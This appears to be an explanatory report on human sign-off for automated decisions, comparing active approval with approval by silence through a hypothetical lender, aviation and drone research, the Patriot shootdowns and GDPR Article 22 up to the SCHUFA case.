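# Human Sign-off on Automated Decisions: Approval by Action, Approval by Silence, and Meaningful Human Involvement

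## Two ways to let an automated decision take effect

A human sign-off is a step in an automated process where a person can approve, change or reject a computer's proposed decision before it affects anyone. Many organisations that automate decisions about credit, recruitment or social benefits keep this step as a safeguard.

Human sign-off on an automated decision takes two forms. Under affirmative approval, the decision takes effect only after a named person acts to approve it. Under passive approval, it takes effect through elapsed time, silence or a preset default unless the person stops it. The same model, staff and screen can be used for either form, but if the person does nothing, the decision takes effect only under passive approval.

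### From output to effect

Suppose someone applies for a loan. The lender's software adds a credit record and perhaps some account data to the application form, and a model turns all this into a score. A rule compares the score with a threshold and produces a proposed decision, in this case a refusal. The proposal sits in a queue and has no effect on the applicant until the lender's system releases it by sending a letter and closing the application.

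People can influence this process at many points, from managers choosing the threshold before the first application arrives to auditors sampling old files months later. But they can stop a particular wrong decision from reaching an applicant only between its proposal and its release. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats oversight at this stage as potentially the most consequential kind, because an operator can still intervene before the output takes effect.

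The reviewer is the person who has to approve, change or reject the proposal in that interval. Under human intervention on request, by contrast, a person looks at an automated decision afterwards, because the individual affected has asked. That can correct a bad decision, but only for people who know they can complain and do so. The stakes are highest for a significant decision, meaning one with a legal effect on a person or an effect of similar weight, such as refusal of credit or loss of work.

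Passive approval often comes with a veto window, a fixed period in which a person may stop a decision that will otherwise take effect. It can also work without a window, through a preset default. For example, a screen might show every case with "approve" already ticked and release the whole batch when the reviewer closes it.

Every sign-off also has a timeout rule, written or not, that determines what the system does with a pending decision if no reviewer has answered by the deadline. The system can release the decision, refuse it, hold it or escalate it to somebody else. Refusing a decision means discarding it, so refusing a proposed loan denial does not grant the loan. A process whose timeout rule is "release" is passive approval, even if the screen has an "approve" button and the manual says that a person signs off every case.

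### A lender with 600 refusals a day

In a hypothetical example, a lender's model proposes 600 refusals a day. Of these, 18 (3%) are wrong because the applicants meet the lender's own criteria. A careful reviewer could find each error by reading the file, but nobody knows beforehand which 18 refusals are wrong. Under rule A, a refusal goes out only after a reviewer signs it. Under rule B, it goes out after 24 hours unless a reviewer stops it.

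Suppose every reviewer is ill for a day. Under rule A, no refusals go out and 600 applicants wait. Under rule B, all 600 refusals go out, including the 18 wrong ones. Delay can also harm applicants, since one who needs the money by Friday may lose the purchase. But the lender can see the queue growing, while a wrong refusal that has gone out looks like any other refusal.

Most days lie somewhere in between. Let reviewers open a share *r* of the cases, picked at random, and let them catch a share *d* of the wrong refusals among the cases they open. They sign the rest of what they open. The number of wrong refusals that reach applicants is then:

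- under rule A: 18 × *r* × (1 − *d*)
- under rule B: 18 × (1 − *r* × *d*)

If reviewers open half the files and catch two thirds of the errors in them, 3 wrong refusals take effect under rule A and 300 cases stay pending. Under rule B, 12 wrong refusals take effect and no cases stay pending. The difference in wrong refusals is always 18 × (1 − *r*), the number that nobody opened, so it is zero when reviewers open every file.

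The arithmetic assumes that reviewers are equally good at catching errors under both rules, which only experiments can test. It also shows rule A's weakness. If *d* is zero, reviewers open and sign every file but catch no errors, so all 18 wrong refusals still go out. The result is the same as under rule B with nobody reviewing the files, except that the refusals are signed.

### The scale of automation

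Engineers faced this choice long before lenders did. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and the manipulators and sensors on them. The report is usually cited for the idea that automation comes in levels. Its scale put a series of steps between "automated" and "not automated", the two categories people had tended to use. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999), a study of air traffic control, reprints a ten-level version, paraphrased below.

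| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
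| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it sees fit |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Rule A is at level 5 of the scale and rule B is at level 6. Moving from level 5 to level 6 is the only single step on the scale that changes the effect of human silence from blocking the action to allowing it. A designer may still see the move as a small adjustment for the sake of speed.

The scale describes who may act and when, but not how hard the person's job is. Dekker and Woods criticise the scale and much of the writing around it for not dealing with the mental work of deciding when to step in. The level also doesn't show how carefully the person reviews decisions, since a level 5 reviewer can read nothing while a level 6 reviewer reads every file.

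### Consent and exception

*Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a set of design guidelines written at NASA, calls the two arrangements management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the automation works towards goals the pilot has set but needs the pilot's consent before it starts each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The Airbus A320, for instance, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action. Under management by exception, the automation can do everything the flight requires and does so unless the pilot objects. The flight management systems of the time could fly an entire programmed route this way, and pilots stepped in mostly when air traffic control changed the cleared path, typically during descent.

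Billings saw considerable merit in requiring consent, because it keeps pilots aware of what the system is about to do and lets them object if the timing is wrong. But Billings insisted that the consent be informed, and wrote that researchers still had to work out how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. Adding more confirmations would not solve the problem, because pilots resent tasks that only check that they are still in the cockpit, and they find ways around them. The same concern about perfunctory consent applies to a reviewer with 600 signatures to give.

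In *Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent to exception and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference moved towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. The survey did not measure how well pilots performed under each arrangement, but its findings help to explain why organisations with long queues drift towards rule B. A lender has the workload and the time pressure, but it does not meet the third condition, that the task is not critical, because a refusal that is routine for the lender may be critical for the applicant.

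Management by exception came to engineering from business. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who promoted "scientific management", advised in 1911 that a manager should see only condensed reports, in which an assistant had already marked the unusually good and unusually bad results. This marking mattered because it spared the manager from having to search for exceptions. Rule B as it stands has no such assistant, so the reviewer must find the 18 refusals worth stopping among 600.

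Software can flag doubtful cases for the reviewer, which helps when someone has foreseen the kind of error involved. Dekker and Woods doubted that preset thresholds would catch subtler errors. They prepared working controllers, pilots and dispatchers for a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only in exceptional situations, then had them work through simulated incidents. Early on, the controllers had too little evidence to justify taking control back, and by the time they had enough, the situation had become harder to take over. A lender's reviewer can stop a refusal letter as easily in the twenty-third hour as in the first, but still has to find the case that needs stopping, as a controller does.

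### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Neither rule guarantees that the reviewer's judgement adds anything. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The EDPS attributes this partly to framing, because a recommendation narrows the options a person considers, and says people defer most readily when they don't understand the calculation behind it. It cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced readers.

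Rubber-stamping is approving automated outputs without assessing them. Automation bias can lead to it, but so can pressure from an employer, even when staff do not trust the system. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

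From outside, a rubber stamp and a considered approval look the same, so organisations try to measure the difference. The usual measure is the override rate, the share of automated outputs that reviewers change or reject. Flawless reviewers at the lender would have an override rate of 3%. A rate of zero would show that they caught none of the 18 errors, but a rate of 3% would not show that they caught any, since they might have rejected 18 sound refusals and approved all the wrong ones. A more direct test uses a seeded error, a deliberately wrong case that the organisation places in a reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. The organisation blocks the seeded error from taking effect.

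### Why the law asks whether a person took part

The reviewer also matters under European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An analysis in Privacy Laws & Business (2025) lists online credit applications among the examples, and reads "solely" to mean without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when a person has real influence on a decision before it takes effect, with the authority, competence, information and time to change it. The law allows solely automated decisions with such effects only where they are necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises them, or where the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person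 can still demand human intervention, put their own view and contest the outcome. Whether the restriction applies to the lender can therefore depend on what the reviewer does, which gives the lender a motive to have a reviewer on paper. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, ask how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being "solely" automated, and whether rubber-stamping the output is enough.

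The rule is older than the GDPR. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, traces it to sections 2 and 3 of the French data protection law of 1978. Few countries had a similar rule until the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, whose Article 15 covered solely automated decisions that evaluated such things as a person's creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. The European Commission gave two reasons for the article. It wanted people to have a part in decisions that matter to them, which they lose when an institution judges them by their "data shadow" alone. It also feared that human decision-makers would give a machine's result too much weight because it looked objective, and would abdicate their responsibility. Bygrave interpreted "solely" with this automation bias in mind. On his reading, a decision that formally belongs to a person still falls under Article 15 if nobody actively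 assessed the computer's result before it became final. Lazcoz and de Hert describe the article as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easy to circumvent.

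## Why silence is weak evidence of approval

Under passive approval, a reviewer who agrees with a refusal leaves the same record as one who never saw it. The lender's software registers that 24 hours have passed without an objection and sends the letter. Bygrave thought the legal test should be whether anyone actively assessed the computer's result, and a lapsed deadline doesn't show whether anyone did.

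### What a missing objection can mean

Suppose a refusal enters the queue at 9 a.m. on Monday and goes out at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The reviewer may have read it and agreed, or may have read it, doubted how the model treated some irregular income, and meant to come back to it. The reviewer may have worked through 200 other files without reaching this one, or may have been off sick. The notification may have gone to the inbox of someone who left the company in March. Only the first case is approval, but the refusal takes effect in all five.

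Silence can also hide disagreement. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. Rule B makes holding back easy, because a manager can question an operator who objects but cannot attribute a missing objection to any one person on the shift.

Under rule A, the refusal stays pending if the reviewer is undecided, absent, unaware of the case or still working through other files. A lender using rule B could recover some of the missing information by logging which files reviewers open. The log would identify the unread cases, but it wouldn't show what happened in the others, since a file can stay open for four minutes while the reviewer agrees with the refusal, worries about it or takes a phone call.

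### How much a missing objection is worth

How strongly silence suggests approval depends on how many files reviewers open and how well they read them. Suppose the lender has five reviewers who each work six hours a day, or 1,800 minutes in total. Under rule B, they open 40% of the 600 refusals, spend 7.5 minutes on each and catch half the errors in those files. Under rule A, they must open all 600, which leaves 3 minutes per file, and at that speed they catch only 30% of the errors. For simplicity, assume they never stop a sound refusal.

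| | Rule B | Rule A |
|---|---|---|
| Files that reviewers open | 240 | 600 |
| Minutes per file | 7.5 | 3 |
| Wrong refusals among the opened files | 7.2 | 18 |
| Wrong refusals caught | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Wrong refusals that go out | 14.4 | 12.6 |
| Share of released refusals that nobody opened | 60% | 0% |
| Chance that a released refusal is wrong | 2.4% | 2.1% |

Before any review, each refusal has a 3% chance of being wrong. If it goes out under rule B without an objection, the chance is 2.4%, so the lender learns very little from the silence. The 2.4% is an average across files that reviewers opened and let through, of which about 1.5% are wrong, and files that nobody opened, of which 3% are wrong. The lender's records don't separate the two groups, so the lender has to treat a refusal that someone read for 7.5 minutes the same as one that nobody read.

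The signature under rule A is not worth much more, at 2.1%. Affirmative approval removes the unread cases but does not make anyone careful. The same problem arises when people approve the actions of coding agents. If detection fell below 20%, rule A would catch fewer errors than rule B.

The reviewers would also achieve that 20% if detection were strictly proportional to reading time. Rule A therefore catches more errors only if the first few minutes with a file are more productive than the later ones. They probably are if the typical error is a missing payslip on the first page. If errors show up only after five minutes of comparing bank statements, reviewers with three minutes per file will miss them, and the lender would catch more by having them read 240 files properly. It could still hold the other 360 rather than release them, but that would cause delays.

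### Defaults and the cost of acting

Psychologists and economists have studied people's tendency to do nothing mostly through defaults, the outcomes people get if they don't act. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. They told one group to imagine a place where residents are not donors unless they sign up, and another to imagine one where residents are donors unless they opt out. A third group had to choose, with no default. Although changing the default took only a mouse click, 42% of the first group ended up as donors, compared with 82% of the second and 79% of the third.

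If 79% of the third group agreed when they had to answer, many people in the first group who did nothing were not opposed to donating, and it would be wrong to read their silence as refusal. In the second group, silence gave nearly the same result as asking. So silence can match what people would have decided, but nobody can know this without asking some of them. The lender is in a similar position. Most refusals that go out unopened are sound, but that is due to the model rather than to human review.

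Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent to organ donation across European countries. Between 4% and 28% of citizens counted as consenting where they had to sign up, and between 86% and nearly 100% where they had to opt out. Actual donation rates differed much less and were about 16% higher in the opt-out countries after the researchers controlled for other factors. Nearly universal consent on paper evidently did not mean that nearly everyone whose cooperation a transplant needs had agreed.

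*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 58 studies with about 74,000 participants, found that defaults shifted choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. That is a large effect for this kind of research, though results varied widely and a few studies found no effect or the reverse. Defaults had more effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had.

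These averages are probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations for nudges, the wider group of interventions that includes defaults. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data that year, corrected for publication bias, and estimated an average of 0.04. Their evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, the category of nudges that includes defaults. The organ donation result is therefore a poor guide to the size of a typical default effect.

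It is an even poorer guide to the size of the effect on case reviewers. The people in these studies were mostly choosing for themselves, often on matters with no right answer, whereas a reviewer chooses for someone else, is paid to examine the case, and has criteria to apply. The idea that people treat a default as a recommendation also cannot explain a difference between the lender's two rules, since the model recommends refusal under both.

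The effort of acting is a factor for reviewers as well as consumers. Under rule B, letting a refusal go through takes no effort, while stopping one takes reading, a click and probably a written reason. A reviewer may have to decide hundreds of times a day whether to make that effort, rather than once as a consumer does, while a manager watches the length of the queue.

### Experiments on consent and exception

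Aviation is a closer comparison, because pilots and drone operators supervise automation as part of their job. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reviewed the research on pilots whose role had shifted from flying the aircraft to monitoring the systems that fly it. These pilots took fewer incorrect control actions but more often failed to step in when necessary. In flight simulator studies, pilots who had delegated a task often monitored it too loosely to detect problems. Every wrong refusal that goes out under rule B is a failure to step in, so this trend is a bad sign for the lender, although Olson's review gives no rates to put into the table above.

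A few experiments have directly compared management by consent with management by exception. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise up to four simulated drones under manual control, consent or exception. Consent produced the best performance and the best awareness of the situation. In a follow-up two years later, Ruff and colleagues found no difference between consent and exception. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) describes both results and reports a further experiment that made the comparison less clear.

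Cummings and Mitchell gave 12 people four simulated drones each and a timetable of targets to destroy. Three people used each of four versions of the software. The first version showed the timetable as a table of text, the second showed it as a graphical timeline, and the third added warnings of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes to the timeline. In these three versions, the operator had to arm and fire every weapon. In the fourth, the computer armed and fired by itself, and the operator had up to 30 seconds beforehand to veto each action. Everyone completed a quiet session with 7 unexpected events and a busy one with 13.

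During the sessions, the experimenters cancelled some targets by chat message, and an operator who missed or forgot the message could destroy a cancelled target. This happened eight times, seven of them in the busy session. Operators with the veto made more of these errors than those with the two timeline versions, and Cummings and Mitchell took this as evidence of automation bias. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) state without qualification in the executive summary of their fuller report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, that the veto version had more catastrophic events.

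The 12 people made only eight errors in total, too few to support that conclusion, and the differences between the versions were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878). Operators with the plain text table also did badly on this measure, even though they fired every weapon by hand.

On other measures the veto version did well. Its operators left drones waiting for attention for less time than operators of any other version, and in the busy session they scored higher than those whose software recommended schedule changes. That third version came last, and Cummings and Mitchell treat it as the nearest equivalent to management by consent. But it was at level 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, not level 5, and its problems came from the scheduling advice. Operators became preoccupied with the busy periods that the display highlighted and kept asking headquarters to postpone targets, while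 drones that needed immediate attention waited. We can therefore learn little from its results about the effect of asking people for approval.

Cummings and Mitchell still advised against management by exception where a mistaken action could do great harm, as with weapons, and thought it more suitable for reconnaissance. That advice is reasonable, but it rests more on the severity of possible mistakes than on their results. The experiments together do not show that people catch more errors when their consent is required. They are also small simulations in which operators handled several moving vehicles at once, which is unlike reading loan files. But the drone task resembles the lender's in one respect, because the information that made a strike wrong arrived separately, in a chat box. A reviewer can likewise see a refusal that looks sound on the screen while the payslip that would overturn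 it is in another department's inbox.

Consent on its own has also performed poorly. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, because either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse the proposed action, but they often missed the conflict and consented, especially when time was short. They did worst when the automation caused the conflict, particularly when it did more than they expected.

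The study shows that experienced professionals can consent to something without understanding it, though it can't show which rule is better because it had no management-by-exception condition. A loan reviewer could face the same problem with a "refuse" button that also lowers the applicant's existing overdraft limit. Even a reviewer who checks the refusal carefully may approve the lower limit without knowing about it. More time would help, but it wouldn't fix the causes Olson and Sarter identified, which were poor feedback from the system and pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

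People sometimes check automated advice before accepting it. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a drone-routing experiment in which participants took longer when the task was highly automated, because they stopped to verify advice from an aid they knew was imperfect. Conscientious reviewers should do this, but it uses up the time the automation was supposed to save. A lender that budgets 3 minutes per file has assumed that its reviewers will do less of this checking.

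### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot can run under either of the arrangements this report compares. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its operators after the shootdowns.

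The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the descending aircraft matched the computer's broad criteria for a radar-homing missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. On this account the crew launched the missile themselves, so the incident is not a clear example of people allowing an automated action by not vetoing it.

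The incident does show how little a minute of human judgement can add. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew also had almost no other information to check the computer's classification against. The Tornado's identification transponder had a fault. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

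After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley recounts that they left the system in automatic mode but had units keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. In effect, they required a human action before the system could fire on its own. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18.

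The order was a deliberate act by an identifiable person, but it was not a decision to fire. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Pilots make the same kind of mistake. Olson describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 after its crew tried to enter a descent angle of 3.0 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

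An approval step that mixes the two rules has a similar weakness. Suppose the lender holds mortgage refusals until someone signs them but releases credit card refusals after 24 hours. A reviewer who has doubts about a card refusal may leave it until tomorrow, mistakenly believing it will be held. The drone research gives some reason to expect this. Ruff and Calhoun report that operators performed worse when two linked tasks had different levels of automation than when the levels were similar, apparently because they lost track of what the automation was set to do.

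The Patriot crews also faced an unfavourable ratio of real to false alarms. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Patriot did well against the missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths. But its largely automatic protocol was suited to heavy missile attacks, and the crews were working with many friendly aircraft overhead. Even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually, and the crew would then need to doubt a system they had learned to trust. The board recommended a protocol with more operator oversight and control.

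Two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units in the war (18%) hit friendly aircraft. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, Hawley argues that the causes of the failure arose well before the operators sat down. Tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the training relied on rote drills and did not reflect this. The Army had also put inexperienced people in key positions. The general who requested the study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

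After the second shootdown, the Air Force switched to strict affirmative approval. Patriot units could not fire, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this to work, so the new rule effectively took Patriot out of combat. This is a real argument for passive approval when waiting for a person would itself cause the disaster. Delaying a loan refusal can hurt the applicant, but the lender can't plausibly claim the same urgency.

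### Who decided?

If an applicant asks who refused the loan, a lender using rule A can say who approved the refusal and when. A lender using rule B can only say that the deadline passed without an objection, because several people contributed to the refusal but none of them decided it. The reviewer on duty can truthfully say they never saw the file. The manager who chose the 24-hour window never saw it either, and the developers who built the model were not thinking of this applicant.

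People are usually responsible for failing to object only if they had a duty to act, knew or should have known that action was necessary, and were able to take it. A reviewer who was ill or never received the notification does not meet those conditions. A reviewer who had time that day for only 48 of the 120 files in an equal share of the queue does not meet them for the files they could not open. To blame anyone fairly, the lender would have to establish why each reviewer did not object, and it has kept no record of that.

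The inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns faced the same difficulty. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not ending the engagement after launch, since operators can abort a missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. A spokeswoman for US Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

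In the Tornado case, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within existing procedures. The Ministry of Defence summary lists eight contributory factors, from the computer's classification criteria to the routing of aircraft, and does not single out any individual. That may well be the right way to explain a complicated wartime accident, but it would be an odd way for a lender to explain a routine refusal.

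A signature can also put responsibility on the wrong person. The EDPS warns that organisations should not use human involvement to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. In the hurried version of rule A, reviewers sign 12.6 wrong refusals a day because the lender gave them three minutes per file. The record correctly shows who signed, but most of the blame belongs to whoever set the pace.

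Passive approval can be more candid than active approval if the lender admits that the software makes the decisions and names a manager who is accountable for allowing it to. Similarly, some laws treat an authority's silence as a decision by the authority, rather than by an official who may never have opened the file. But a lender that admits the software decides can't also tell applicants that a person approved their refusal.

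## When EU law treats a decision as solely automated

A lender can lawfully let software make its decisions if it meets the conditions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Saying that human reviewers make the decisions does not exempt the lender from those conditions unless the reviewers actually do.

Lawyers used to disagree about what kind of right Article 22(1) gives people. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) treated it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. *Why we're concerned about the WP29's guidelines on machine learning*, published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, objected that this turned a right to opt out into a full ban. Under an opt-out right, the lender could have automated the refusal of any applicant who never objected, relying on the applicant's silence as well as its reviewers'.

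In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule on solely automated decisions is a prohibition. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the ban applies even if nobody invokes it. A lender must therefore work out whether the ban covers its decisions before it sends any refusals.

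### Decision and effect

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, but it doesn't define the word. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, adds that a decision may include a "measure", and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such a refusal is clearly a decision. It is harder to tell whether a score or ranking that somebody else uses later is also one, which was the main issue in SCHUFA.

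The decision must also have a significant legal or practical effect. A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, as when an authority denies a benefit that the law grants or a company cancels a contract. Nobody has a legal right to a loan, so a refusal usually has to qualify through its practical effects. Under the Working Party's guidelines, the relevant factors are whether a decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact is prolonged or permanent, and whether it could lead to exclusion or discrimination. The guidelines include decisions about credit eligibility as an example. Most targeted advertising does not have a significant enough effect.

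If the decision is significant, the lender has to ask whether it rests solely on automated processing. This is where the reviewer comes in.

### What the guidelines require of a reviewer

Article 22 does not define "solely" either, so lawyers usually turn to the Working Party's guidelines, known by their document number, WP251. The Working Party, an advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, revised the guidelines in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced it that May and endorsed the guidelines. They don't bind the courts, but they are a good indication of how regulators will read the article.

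WP251 describes two clear cases. A decision is not solely automated if a person reviews what is in effect the software's recommendation and takes other factors into account before making the final decision. It is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, because an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* gives the example of employees who rubber-stamp the profiles.

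For cases in between, WP251 requires meaningful oversight rather than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. At the lender, this rules out a junior employee who needs a manager's permission to overturn a refusal, and a manager who has full authority but doesn't know how to read a bank statement.

The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. *Profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, says the reviewer should analyse all *available* data, which is closer to the wording of the 2017 draft. The final wording is more realistic, since a lender may hold thousands of transactions for one applicant, most of them irrelevant. It is still demanding, because a reviewer who sees only a score and a proposed refusal has not considered the relevant data, however long they spend on the case.

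WP251 says the organisation should record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it happens, in its data protection impact assessment, a written analysis the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. The lender should therefore define its reviewers' role when it designs the process, rather than after an applicant complains.

None of this sets a minimum reading time or override rate, and "actual influence" is hard to apply. A reviewer who reads a file carefully and agrees with the refusal leaves the outcome unchanged, just as a rubber-stamper does. The careful reviewer still had influence, in the sense that they, unlike the rubber-stamper, would have changed the outcome if they had found a mistake, but this difference cannot be seen in any single file. National courts have had to apply the standard to real reviewers, as in the Dutch cases about drivers whom Uber removed from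 its platform.

### Exceptions and safeguards

If the refusal is both significant and solely automated, it is lawful only under one of three exceptions in Article 22(2).

The contract exception covers decisions that are "necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract" with the person. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* notes that the guidelines (WP251) define "necessary" narrowly. The organisation must show that it needs this kind of processing, taking into account whether it could use a less privacy-intrusive method. Efficiency alone does not make automated processing necessary, but a high volume of cases can. The guidelines give the example of an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot practically draw up a shortlist without first sifting them automatically.

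The second exception applies where EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion. The lender would need a law that authorises this kind of decision, and a general permission to run a bank is unlikely to be enough.

The third is explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if the lender turns away everyone who withholds it, so in practice a lender relying on consent needs to offer a decision by a person as an alternative. The applicant must also actively consent, because Recital 32 of the GDPR rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. The GDPR has no equally explicit rule for reviewers, but it would be odd if a reviewer's silence could turn an automated decision into a human one when an applicant's silence cannot even authorise it.

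Article 22(3) sets the minimum safeguards under the contract and consent exceptions, including human intervention on request. A law that authorises solely automated decisions must provide its own safeguards. Article 22(4) restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin. Solely automated decisions may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and suitable protections must be in place in either case. This restriction can affect a lender that analyses bank accounts, because payments to a clinic or a church can reveal sensitive information.

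### Involvement before the decision and intervention after it

Human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22(1) only if it happens before the decision is made. Letting people request a human review afterwards does not stop the decision from being solely automated, though organisations sometimes argue that it does. The right to human intervention in Article 22(3) exists because the decision was solely automated, and organisations must offer it to rely on the contract or consent exception.

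WP251 asks for similar qualities in both kinds of reviewer. Someone who reviews a decision on request also needs the authority and capability to change it, and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant has added. These additions can give review on request an advantage over earlier review, because the applicant may know about something missing from the file, such as a payslip.

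Review on request also leaves much more time per file. Suppose the lender sends all 600 refusals automatically and its five reviewers only answer requests for review, which come from 10% of the rightly refused applicants and 20% of the wrongly refused. That makes about 62 files a day, so the reviewers have 29 minutes for each instead of 3. If they correct every mistake they see, they reverse 3.6 wrong refusals a day, the same number as under rule B in the earlier example, and the other 14.4 stand.

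The two processes would leave the same number of errors uncorrected, but the errors would fall on different people. Under rule B, a wrong refusal is caught only if a reviewer happens to open the file, whereas review on request relies on the applicant knowing about the right and having the time and confidence to use it. Wrongly refused applicants who do ask for review get their loan late, perhaps after losing the purchase. The request rates here are invented, and the lender could raise them with a simple form and a clear letter. If 30% of the wrongly refused applicants asked, and the reviewers still corrected every mistake, they would put right 5.4 refusals a day, as many as the hurried reviewers caught under rule A. All 600 refusals would still be solely automated in law.

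### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

So far the lender has both calculated the score and made the decision. Often, though, one company calculates the score and an employee of another acts on it. In SCHUFA, the Court had to decide whether that employee's involvement takes the first company's score outside Article 22.

SCHUFA, a German company, supplies banks and other businesses with information about people's creditworthiness. Its software calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete some entries she considered wrong. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined broadly how it calculated such scores, but cited trade secrecy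 in refusing to disclose which elements it had used and how it weighted them. The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ challenged this before the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU in October 2021.

According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA*, SCHUFA argued that it only assisted its customers and therefore fell outside Article 22. On this view, the bank made the decision, and SCHUFA supplied one of the things the bank considered.

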